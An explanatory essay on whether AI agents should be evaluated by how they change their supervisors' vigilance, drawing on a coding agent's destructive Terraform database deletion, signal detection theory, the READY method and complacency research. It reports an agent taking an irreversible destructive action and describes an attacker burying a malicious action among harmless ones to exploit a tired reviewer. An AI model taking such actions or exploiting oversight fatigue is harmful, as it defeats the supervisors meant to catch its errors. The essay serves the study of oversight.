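# Should AI agents be scored on how they change their supervisors' vigilance?

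## Agents, supervisors and what vigilance means

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with limited human direction. It usually works under a supervisor, a person who approves, monitors or reviews the work and can stop or correct it. Evaluations mostly record whether the agent completed the task. But an agent that works well may leave its supervisor less attentive, more trusting or slower to check its work. It is an open question whether evaluations should count that change in the agent's score.

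On the night of 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service. He described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under his newsletter name, alexeyondata. The agent was running Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what exists in a "state file". Grigorev noticed that Terraform was creating a long list of things he already had, so he stopped the agent and asked why. The state file was on his old computer, and without it Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure. He went to fetch it while the agent deleted the duplicates. The agent then unpacked his archive, which replaced the current state file with an older one describing his live course platform. The agent said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this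 would be cleaner than removing items separately, and Grigorev let it. "That looked logical," he wrote. The command deleted a database holding two and a half years of student work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon recovered the data a day later from a copy that Grigorev could not see.

A task score for that night would correctly show a failure. If the right state file had been in place, the score would have shown a success, even though Grigorev's decision to let the command run would have been just as unexamined. The proposal is to report both whether the agent did the task and how it changed its supervisor's vigilance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) comes close to this. It criticizes developers for judging agents largely by speed, accuracy and throughput while treating human oversight as a separate matter, and argues that they should give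 the supervisor's needs the same weight as the agent's capability. Scoring agents on how they change vigilance would be one way to do that.

Grigorev's story cannot show that Claude Code made him less watchful. It was eleven at night, and the second mistake came with a sensible-sounding reason, whereas the first had come with a long and obviously wrong list. The agent had earlier advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he overruled it to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. He blamed himself, and afterwards took away the agent's permission to run any commands.

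### Three forms of supervision

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual taxonomy of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. With a coding agent, these roles become approving each action, watching a run, and reviewing finished work, although the reviewer more often checks one piece of code than a long record. To get approval, the agent prompts the supervisor for permission to take a single action. Supervisors have considerable control over the number of prompts. Nolan (2026) reported in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Claude Code's settings let users decide which actions need permission, and that some coders prefer fewer interruptions to save time.

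In practice people mix these forms, but they neglect watching the agent while it works. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from a single large technology company, and found that they rarely did this. The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's output afterwards, and they also put effort in beforehand, by restricting what the agent could touch and agreeing a plan with it. Many then took shortcuts in the review, treating the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, or passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Most of the 21 experienced users of coding agents surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026) also preferred occasional contact: 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most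 common worry, shared by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that pass review.

Vigilance means something different for each kind of supervisor. Someone answering prompts has to read each one before agreeing to it. Someone watching a run has to spot the odd line in a log that is mostly fine. A reviewer has to find a fault in someone else's code that appears to work.

### Trust, reliance, checking and vigilance

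Trust is the supervisor's belief that the agent will do the task properly. Reliance is acting on the agent's output, and it becomes overreliance when the supervisor accepts output that is wrong. Checking means observable acts of verification, such as reading code, running a test or asking for evidence. Vigilance is a sustained readiness to notice the agent's errors and act on them.

Trust, reliance, checking and vigilance can easily vary independently, so they do not form a single scale from trust to checking. One developer who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues read and approved every line of agent-written code because colleagues made decisions that depended on his knowing exactly how it worked. He would have had that reason however much he trusted the agent. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design did not matter. He relied on it heavily and checked very little, but this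 did not require much trust because a mistake would do little harm. Checking can also involve little vigilance. A supervisor who reruns a test that the agent has already passed learns almost nothing, yet the log records the rerun and not the quiet reading that may be about to reveal a bug.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction among three kinds of oversight. They applied it in a study of programmers who often missed planted faults while feeling confident. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. Behavioral oversight is what they observably did to get or weigh evidence beyond the agent's first output. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the fault. Grigorev says that while the destroy command ran, he believed it was removing only the duplicates. He did not open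 the state file, and he did not catch the error.

Effective oversight seems like the one to score, since it is the only one of the three that depends on the outcome. On its own, though, it is a seriously flawed measure, because a supervisor who rejects everything the agent does will catch every error but make the agent useless.

### Catches, false alarms and the threshold for objecting

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, addresses this defect. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it as a framework for studying how people detect AI systems' errors. The theory uses two rates. The catch rate, H, is the share of the agent's errors that the supervisor detects and stops or corrects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the agent's correct actions that the supervisor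 wrongly rejects.

The theory assumes that every action leaves the supervisor with some impression of how wrong it looks. Errors look worse on average than correct actions, but the two overlap, and in the basic model each forms a bell curve of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. At a d′ of zero the supervisor cannot tell errors from correct work at all. The response threshold is the point on the scale beyond which the supervisor objects. One common measure of it, c, gives its distance from the midpoint between the two curves, so that a higher c means the supervisor demands stronger evidence before objecting. With z standing for the conversion of a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, the formulas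 are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose a supervisor begins by catching 80% of an agent's errors and wrongly rejecting 10% of its correct actions. After some months, the figures are 50% and 2%. Almost all of the fall in catches comes from a higher threshold for objecting, which rose from 0.22 to 1.03. Sensitivity, the supervisor's ability to tell good work from bad, barely changed, going from about 2.1 to 2.05. The supervisor now objects only when something looks very wrong.

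If a supervisor with the same starting point begins to approve three in every eight actions without reading them, the catch rate also falls to 50%. But the false-alarm rate falls only to about 6%, because the supervisor still judges the other actions as before.

| Supervisor | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later, objecting less readily | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 1.03 |
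| Later, approving three in eight unread | 50% | 6.25% | 1.53 | 0.77 |

Both later supervisors have become less vigilant in the ordinary sense, since vigilance includes acting on an error as well as noticing it. Counting only the errors they catch would not distinguish them. The one who has stopped reading needs a reason to look, while the one who objects less readily is already looking and may need only to hear how often the agent is wrong.

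Whether the stricter threshold is a mistake depends on how harmful missed errors are compared with false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are errors. At first the supervisor misses 10 of them and wrongly rejects 95 correct actions. With the stricter threshold, the same supervisor misses 25 and wrongly rejects 19. The share of correct judgments rises from 89.5% to 95.6%, but two and a half times as many errors get through. The change is an improvement only if a missed error does less harm than about five false alarms.

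*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which treats the checking of AI-assisted work as a detection task, gives the general rule. The best threshold is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence must be if the action is an error than if it is correct:

β* = [P(correct) / P(error)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

Here V_CR and V_H are the values of leaving correct work alone and of catching an error, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. In the basic model, a supervisor's actual β equals e raised to the power d′ × c, or about 1.6 at the start of the example and 8.2 at the end. If one action in twenty is an error, the starting threshold is ideal when errors matter roughly twelve times as much as false alarms, and the final threshold is ideal when they matter a little over twice as much. The best threshold also rises as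 an agent's errors become rarer, so a supervisor who objects less to a better agent may just have learned that it makes fewer errors.

These measures need a fair number of errors. If a supervisor catches four out of four, z and d′ are both infinite. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also recommends, adds one half to the number of catches and one to the number of errors, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. This makes the calculation possible, but four errors still provide little evidence about a supervisor.

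### A level, a change and a cause

The example compares one supervisor at two times. A single reading would show only a level of vigilance, and people's levels differ for reasons unrelated to any agent. If careful engineers use one agent and hurried beginners use another, the first agent's errors will meet more resistance, but the agent deserves no credit for that. An evaluation would therefore have to report the vigilance effect, which is the change in a supervisor's vigilance caused by working with a given agent, compared with a reference agent or condition.

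It is hard to establish that an agent caused a change in its supervisor's vigilance. A supervisor may check less in the second month because the agent has been reliable, because the workload has doubled, or because someone redesigned the approval screen. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that the way AI help is presented can by itself change how much evidence people require. Its 290 online participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI, and the others had prepared AI output that was calibrated to be right 70% of the time and differed only in how it was presented. People who received a recommendation accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people with no AI, and their response criterion (c) was 0.19 to 0.34 lower, depending on the design. People who could explore the evidence but got no recommendation did not differ significantly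 from those without AI. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups.

Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but did not keep the threshold from shifting. Benk and Miller call this a finding about experts, which seems too strong because the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles. No one in the experiment supervised an agent, so the size of the shift is weak evidence about coding or office work. But the threshold did move with the interface, so a comparison of two agents with different interfaces could easily mistake an effect of the interface for an effect of the agent.

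An agent often comes with its own interface, which complicates evaluation. Claude Code, for example, includes permission settings. An evaluator could reasonably test the model alone, with the interface held fixed, or the whole product as sold, and the two tests may give different results. Workload is simpler because the supervisor's employer sets it, so a fair comparison has to keep it constant.

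### What a supervisor needs

Vigilance is also only one of the things that supervision depends on. The effectiveness of human oversight has legal weight because the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective supervisor needs four things: the power to make a relevant difference, enough knowledge of the situation to see when and how to act, the self-control to choose an action and follow it through, and the intention to do the job properly. They place attention under self-control, and consider oversight ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. In their view, skill, training and motivation help a person meet these conditions but are not conditions themselves, while exhaustion and time pressure make the conditions harder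 to meet. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the knowledge condition into three parts: the relevant information has to be available, and the supervisor has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Grigorev had the power to stop the agent and had used it within the previous hour or so. He evidently wanted to protect his database. But he didn't know that the agent had replaced the state file, which he could have found out by looking.

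## Why task results alone can rank agents wrongly

Suppose agent A makes 5 errors in every 100 tasks and its supervisor catches 60% of them, leaving 2. Agent B makes 3 errors in every 100 tasks, but its supervisor has largely stopped checking and catches 20%, leaving 2.4. A benchmark that runs each agent alone would rank B first, although people who depend on the finished work would be slightly better off with A.

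Those people depend on the joint outcome, which is the result of agent and supervisor together after the supervisor's corrections and misses. In its simplest form it is

escaped errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

This leaves out correct work that the supervisor wrongly rejects and the time spent supervising, which is probably greater for A. It still shows how much vigilance can change a ranking. B would tie with A if its supervisor caught a third of its errors. If B made fewer than 2 errors per 100 tasks, it would beat A even with a supervisor who never checked its work. A large enough lead in task results therefore decides the ranking, however vigilant the supervisors are.

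*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses the same multiplication to argue for scoring people and AI together. If a laboratory researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%, 6% of hazards get past both, assuming their misses are independent. If the researcher is tired on a night shift and spots only 50%, the figure is 15%. Misses are more likely to be independent when an assistant looks for hazards separately than when a supervisor judges an agent's work after seeing it. Radpour considers the most dangerous case to be a person uncritically accepting wrong output. The catch rate in the formula therefore has to come from supervisors working with the agent being scored, since their record with another agent may not carry over.

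### Can a better AI give a worse result?

At least one experiment found a reversal like the invented one. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI recommendations on job applications. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the lower-quality AI, who spent more time and effort. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) reports that the experiment involved 181 recruiters and 44 applications. The AI only gave advice, so this is indirect evidence about agents.

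Better AI does not always have this effect. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports on an AI assistant for legal review that did better than unassisted people on every requirement they had to check. People working with it generally did better than the AI alone. They caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from following its correct recommendations than they lost from the mistakes they missed.

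Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, give a mathematical account of when a reversal should happen. In their model, a worker spends a fixed time t₀ setting up each project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then spends a time t reviewing and correcting the output. The AI succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−αs), where s is its scale and α is how well scale translates into success at this kind of task. If the AI fails, the worker repairs the project with probability 1 − exp(−t). The chance that the project succeeds is then

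p = 1 − exp(−αs − t)

A worker with C hours can complete C / (t + t₀) projects and chooses t to maximize total successes. The worker knows the AI's scale but has to guess α.

If the worker guesses the AI's success rate correctly, a better AI never lowers the joint result, even though the worker reviews each project less. If the worker overrates the AI by enough, the joint result falls over part of the range as the AI improves, and at some point it is worse than what the worker would achieve alone. Suppose each project takes one hour to set up. A worker without AI does best by spending about 1.15 more hours on each project, and gets 0.32 successes per hour. With an AI that succeeds 20% of the time, a worker who knows this rate reviews each project for about 0.81 hours and gets 0.36 successes per hour. A worker who thinks the same AI succeeds half the time does no review and gets 0.20.

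In this model, checking less causes a loss only when it is based on a mistaken estimate. Qi and Wang expect such mistakes to last because an AI's performance varies between tasks and new models arrive within months. Incentives can weaken checking even when nobody is mistaken. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Wharton professor Gérard Cachon points out that motivating careful inspection costs more as AI improves.

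A reversal can also happen without anyone becoming less vigilant. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) describes one way, in which a worker treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own when much of it is the same, and so counts the shared part twice. The general idea predates AI agents. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argued that an AI's accuracy matters mainly on the cases where people accept its recommendation. They held human accuracy fixed, so changes in vigilance played no part. In their experiments, training models for teamwork usually raised the expected payoff, but the payoff the team would actually have received fell on all four real datasets.

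### READY and the reviewer it assumes

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set out a practical method for evaluating an agent together with its supervisor. They work mainly at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Their method, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), measures how much human review an agent needs to reach a required level of reliability.

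In the version they tested, the agent first works through a set of representative cases alone. Evaluators record whether each result was right and how confident the agent said it was. They then consider a simple policy that accepts every result above some confidence threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and h is the success rate of human review on the others. Because review comes after the agent has finished, evaluators can try many thresholds on the same recorded runs. They use half of the cases to find the threshold that needs the least review while keeping R at least five percentage points above the target. They then apply that threshold unchanged to the other half. The agent qualifies only if a 95% lower confidence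 bound on R reaches the target.

Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 systems and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases to reach a target of 76%, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so more of its work could go unreviewed.

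The task results here hid an important difference in the reviewers' workload. The study could not have found a difference in their vigilance, because nobody carried out the reviews. Chatrath and colleagues state that they assumed human review would succeed 90% of the time for every agent. They also report each agent's break-even h, the lowest review success rate at which its chosen policy would still qualify. It is 0.805 for GPT-5.4 and 0.677 for Sonnet 5, so Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify with much worse reviewing. For GPT-5.6-Luna it is 0.890, which leaves almost no room for reviewers to be less careful than assumed.

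They also repeated the procedure with other values of h. The table gives the share of cases that four of the systems would have to send to a human to meet the 76% target.

| Assumed success of human review | Opus 5 | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22.4% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 21.3% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 100% | 10.4% | 15.5% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 is 27 points with the weakest reviewers and less than 2 points with perfect ones. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, which were equally accurate alone, change places twice. Some of this is an artifact, because the agents state only a limited number of confidence levels, so the amount of review changes in jumps. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets. Still, the comparison depends a good deal on how good reviewers are assumed to be, and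 that assumption is the same for every agent.

The formula would allow a separate, measured h for each agent. That number would combine the two rates from signal detection theory. If b is the share of reviewed cases that the agent got right, H the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

h = b(1 − F) + (1 − b)H

provided that the reviewer fixes every error caught and spoils every correct result wrongly rejected. Suppose b is one half. The supervisor in the earlier example, whose catch rate fell from 80% to 50% while false alarms fell from 10% to 2%, would bring h down from 0.85 to 0.74.

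Suppose an agent has this kind of effect on its reviewers. It handles 70% of cases unreviewed and gets 85% of them right, so c is 0.7 and a is 0.85. With h at 0.95, R is 0.595 + 0.285, or 0.88. If working with the agent lowers h to 0.70, R falls to 0.595 + 0.21, or 0.805. That is 75 more failures per 1,000 cases, with no change in what the agent does. A rival with the same c that left h at 0.95 would match that R even if it got only 74.3% of its unreviewed cases right. The loss in R is the fall in h multiplied by the share of cases that people review, so it shrinks as the agent handles more cases unreviewed.

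Two experiments give reasons to doubt that h is high and the same for every agent, though neither involved people supervising agents. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, the kind that READY's policy would send to a person. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions, although they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Reviewers might therefore do a worse job of checking an agent that sounds confident than one that does not.

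### A reviewer who tires

In READY's clinical study, h stays the same however many cases a reviewer has already seen. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. The setting is a coding agent whose proposed actions pass through a guard, a program that gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard allows actions below a threshold and escalates the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability depends on ℓ, the number of escalations so far:

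r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. With C at 25, the reviewer's reliability, r(ℓ), is 100% for the first 25 escalations and falls by two percentage points with each one after that. It is 60% at the 45th escalation and reaches its floor of 20% at the 65th. A dangerous action gets through if the guard allows it, or if the guard escalates it and the reviewer approves it. The reviewer approves an escalated dangerous action with probability 1 − r(ℓ).

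Turan ran this model on 125 coding actions, of which 83 counted as dangerous, and varied the guard's threshold.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety peaks below full escalation in all three cases because harmless actions use up attention that reviewers need for dangerous ones. A task score would rate two agents with equal error rates the same, even if one used up more of its reviewer's attention by asking permission more often. In this model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would be fully reliable at the last of 20 approval prompts but 30% reliable at the last of 60.

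The study had no human reviewers, and Turan says the peak follows from assuming that reviewers tire. The capacities, the slope and the floor are also assumed. So the model supports the claim that more prompts can make an agent less safe, but it can't be used to determine how many are too many. Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to an earlier model, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026).

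Real reviewers may also change in other ways. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, so they raised more false alarms. Turan's reviewer makes the opposite error, approving too much. The paper also notes that an expert may recover after lunch, whereas Turan's reviewer never recovers.

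Asking less could also make reviewers less careful. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes a system that handles more cases automatically when its operator is overloaded, but warns that this can train the operator to rubber-stamp. It therefore suggests still sending the operator some cases for review. In Turan's equation, a reviewer who gets few escalations is always fresh and careful, which seems too optimistic.

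### Does a separate score count vigilance twice?

If the joint outcome is what matters, there is a good argument against also scoring vigilance. The catch rate is already part of the joint outcome, so an evaluator who deducts points for low vigilance penalizes the agent twice for the same missed errors. This could also produce a wrong ranking. Suppose agent B's supervisor catches 40% of B's 3 errors. Then 1.8 go uncaught, fewer than A's 2, but a penalty for low vigilance might still put A first. By this argument, an evaluator should measure agent and supervisor together for long enough, without scoring vigilance separately.

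An agent's task results and its effect on vigilance should not be added together. For one agent doing one stable kind of work, with frequent errors that eventually come to light, a long trial of the joint outcome would make a separate measure of vigilance unnecessary. But the trial may have to be very long. An evaluator would need about 21,000 supervised tasks with each agent to distinguish 2 missed errors per 100 tasks from 2.4, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing a supervisor catch rate of 60% from one of 20% takes only about 20 errors with each agent, and the evaluator can plant those. (Both figures treat every observation as independent, so a trial with only a few supervisors would need more.) The evaluator can easily measure the agent's error rate by running it alone. Multiplying that rate by the share of planted errors that supervisors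 miss gives an estimate of the joint outcome much sooner than the long trial would, as long as supervisors treat planted errors like real ones.

The case for a separate measure is stronger when the worst errors are rare. A failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks has less than a 4% chance of appearing in a trial of 375 cases, the number READY's clinical study held back for its final test. If it doesn't appear, careful and careless supervisors get the same joint result. READY has an optional limit on severe losses, but Chatrath and colleagues note that an estimate at the 99% level rests mainly on the worst 1% of outcomes. In a sample of 375, that is about four cases.

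A trial of one agent also misses any effect on the supervisor's other work. If someone gets used to approving agent A's actions and then moves to agent B, some of the errors they miss from B are due to a habit formed with A, yet they count against B. How often this happens is uncertain. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) observes that predicting how well an AI system will do at different tasks is notoriously difficult, so supervisors may plausibly fall back on a general impression of AI. The carry-over could also help, if an unreliable agent makes people more careful with the next one. An evaluator could check for carry-over by testing supervisors on a different task or agent after the trial.

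Finally, an agent may start to fail in ways it did not during the trial, for instance after an update or when an attacker manipulates it. Turan simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, with a reviewer whose capacity is 25. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, the reviewer approves the malicious one 40% of the time. If the guard escalates 26%, the reviewer always stops the malicious action. A trial without an attack would not reveal this difference in the reviewer's readiness. A separate measure could, but only if the planted errors include kinds that the agent has not yet made, because a supervisor who has learned where an agent usually goes wrong may catch nearly all of its familiar errors and still miss one somewhere else.

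## How reliable automation lowers attention and skill

Psychologists were studying why people stop noticing faults long before AI agents existed. During the Second World War, airborne radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and clearly motivated, but *Workload Transition* recounts that they missed more blips the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

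In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial one step per second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened about a dozen times in each half-hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

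A falling detection rate does not show whether people got worse at seeing the double jumps or wanted stronger evidence before reporting one. Researchers began using signal detection theory to separate these explanations in the early 1960s, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), and they still disagree. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) cites researchers who think much of the decline comes from people adopting a stricter threshold as their motivation and effort decline. But sensitivity, measured as d′, can fall too. In an 18-minute task described in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), the average fall in d′ was 1.09 times the standard deviation of people's individual changes. Among people who received periodic feedback on their performance, the ratio was 0.40, and their threshold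 also rose less.

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. People doing these tasks raise very few false alarms. A stricter threshold should reduce both catches and false alarms, but *Beyond detection rate* (2025) points out that a false-alarm rate already near zero can barely fall, so the stricter threshold looks like a loss of sensitivity. The same problem would arise with a supervisor who almost never rejects an agent's correct work.

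### Rare faults

Mackworth's double jumps were rare, and rarity alone can raise the share of targets that people miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with cluttered pictures somewhat like baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep correctly answering "no target" start to stop searching sooner.

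Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), repeated the experiment with a change. Twenty people looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among other objects. Ten of them could not correct their answers, and their miss rate rose from 10% when half the pictures contained a tool to 31% when 2% did. Their false-alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. Calculating d′ and c from these averages gives a sensitivity of about 3.7 in both conditions and a threshold that rises from 0.59 to 1.37. This suggests that only the threshold changed, but the calculation is fragile because the two false-alarm rates represent only about seven and six false alarms in total.

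The other ten people could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They missed 27% of the rarest tools before corrections and 10% after. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but answered too quickly, and that rarity has no effect when people can correct themselves. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is too strong for a test of ten people who each saw 20 rare targets, especially since their miss rate after corrections still rose from 4% for common targets to 10% for rare ones. For supervisors, the result suggests that being able to undo an approval would let them correct some errors, though not irreversible ones like the command that deleted Alexey Grigorev's database.

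Much of the effect seems to come from people expecting targets to be rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people looked for road hazards or abnormal blood cells. Rarity made them more reluctant to report a target only when they were told after each answer whether they had been right. Fleck and Mitroff gave no such feedback, but they told people before each set of pictures how common tools would be, so people in both cases knew that targets were rare. Expertise offers little protection, since radiologists and airport security officers have shown much the same pattern as novices.

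A supervisor gets similarly lopsided feedback. When approved work keeps running, the approval seems correct, but a subtle error may not surface for months. The supervisor can therefore come to expect fewer errors than the agent makes.

### Complacency under steady automation

Mackworth's participants watched for the signals themselves, but a person supervising an automated monitor has to notice what it misses. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people do this. Forty people used a PC flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to respond when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes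 for the others.

After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths among people whose system kept changing. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. People seem to have looked less once the system became predictable, even if it was consistently poor. The system's average quality does not explain the difference, because some people in the constant condition had a system that was poor throughout. Of the classic experiments, this one comes closest to comparing two agents, because the systems did the same job but left their supervisors with different levels of vigilance.

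The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied.

### Automation bias

Automation that recommends actions can also mislead people directly. Automation bias is the tendency to favor an automated system's recommendation, or its lack of an alert, over other evidence. It produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it.

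*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid was right on 88 events, gave no prompt on six, and on another six gave a recommendation that the other instruments contradicted. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate.

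| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt from the aid | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| 6 with no prompt from the aid | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| 6 with a wrong recommendation from the aid | 3.92 followed (65%) | No recommendation to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

In the 1999 paper, students with the aid gave five more correct responses over all 100 events than students without it. They did worse on the events where the aid failed, which is the result the paper's summary emphasizes. On average, the aid added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it handled properly and removed about 0.52 for each event it got wrong. It would have stopped being useful if it had failed on about one event in five, assuming that students relied on it just as much. If the events it got wrong were the dangerous ones, it would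 have stopped being useful at a much lower failure rate.

The students underrated the aid. They thought it was reliable about 81% of the time at announcing events and 82% at recommending the right response, when the true figure was 94% for both. In Qi and Wang's model, checking less is harmful only when people overrate the AI, so the model cannot explain why these students followed wrong recommendations with accurate gauges on the same screen. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds, which is a better clue to the cause.

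### Attention, training and expertise

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention links them. A person with several things to do gives less attention to whatever the automation appears to be handling. Some researchers consider this a reasonable response to reliable automation. The neglect tends to grow until the person notices a failure, which brings some attention back.

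Omission errors follow directly from this, since a person who isn't watching a gauge will miss a problem unless the automation flags it. Commission errors are more complicated because some people never look at the contradicting evidence, while others look at it but don't take it in or give it too little weight. A log showing that a supervisor opened the right file would not show whether they took in the evidence or gave it enough weight.

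Skitka's experiment fits this account only partly. If students with the aid had moved their attention to the joystick task, they should have done better at it, but they did not track significantly better than students without the aid. They also reported just as much effort. The aid may have made them less attentive without freeing much attention for anything else.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that practice alone does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. A second experiment in Skitka's report suggests that training can still reduce the bias somewhat. In that experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with the same kind of aid. Those given ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong recommendations, while those whose training explained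 omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59.

The reduction is useful, but people still followed more than two in five wrong recommendations, and the training did not significantly reduce omission errors. Telling students that they must verify every recommendation had no significant effect on either kind of error. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation on the screen, or having a second person help with the monitoring. This suggests that notices asking users to double-check an AI system's output may not work well either.

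### Loss of skill

A lapse of attention can end within minutes, after a break or a fright. Skill fades more slowly, and people need practice to get it back. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in the 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" why people who supervise machines need both attention and skill. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it, but they leave people the parts they do not know how to automate, including monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

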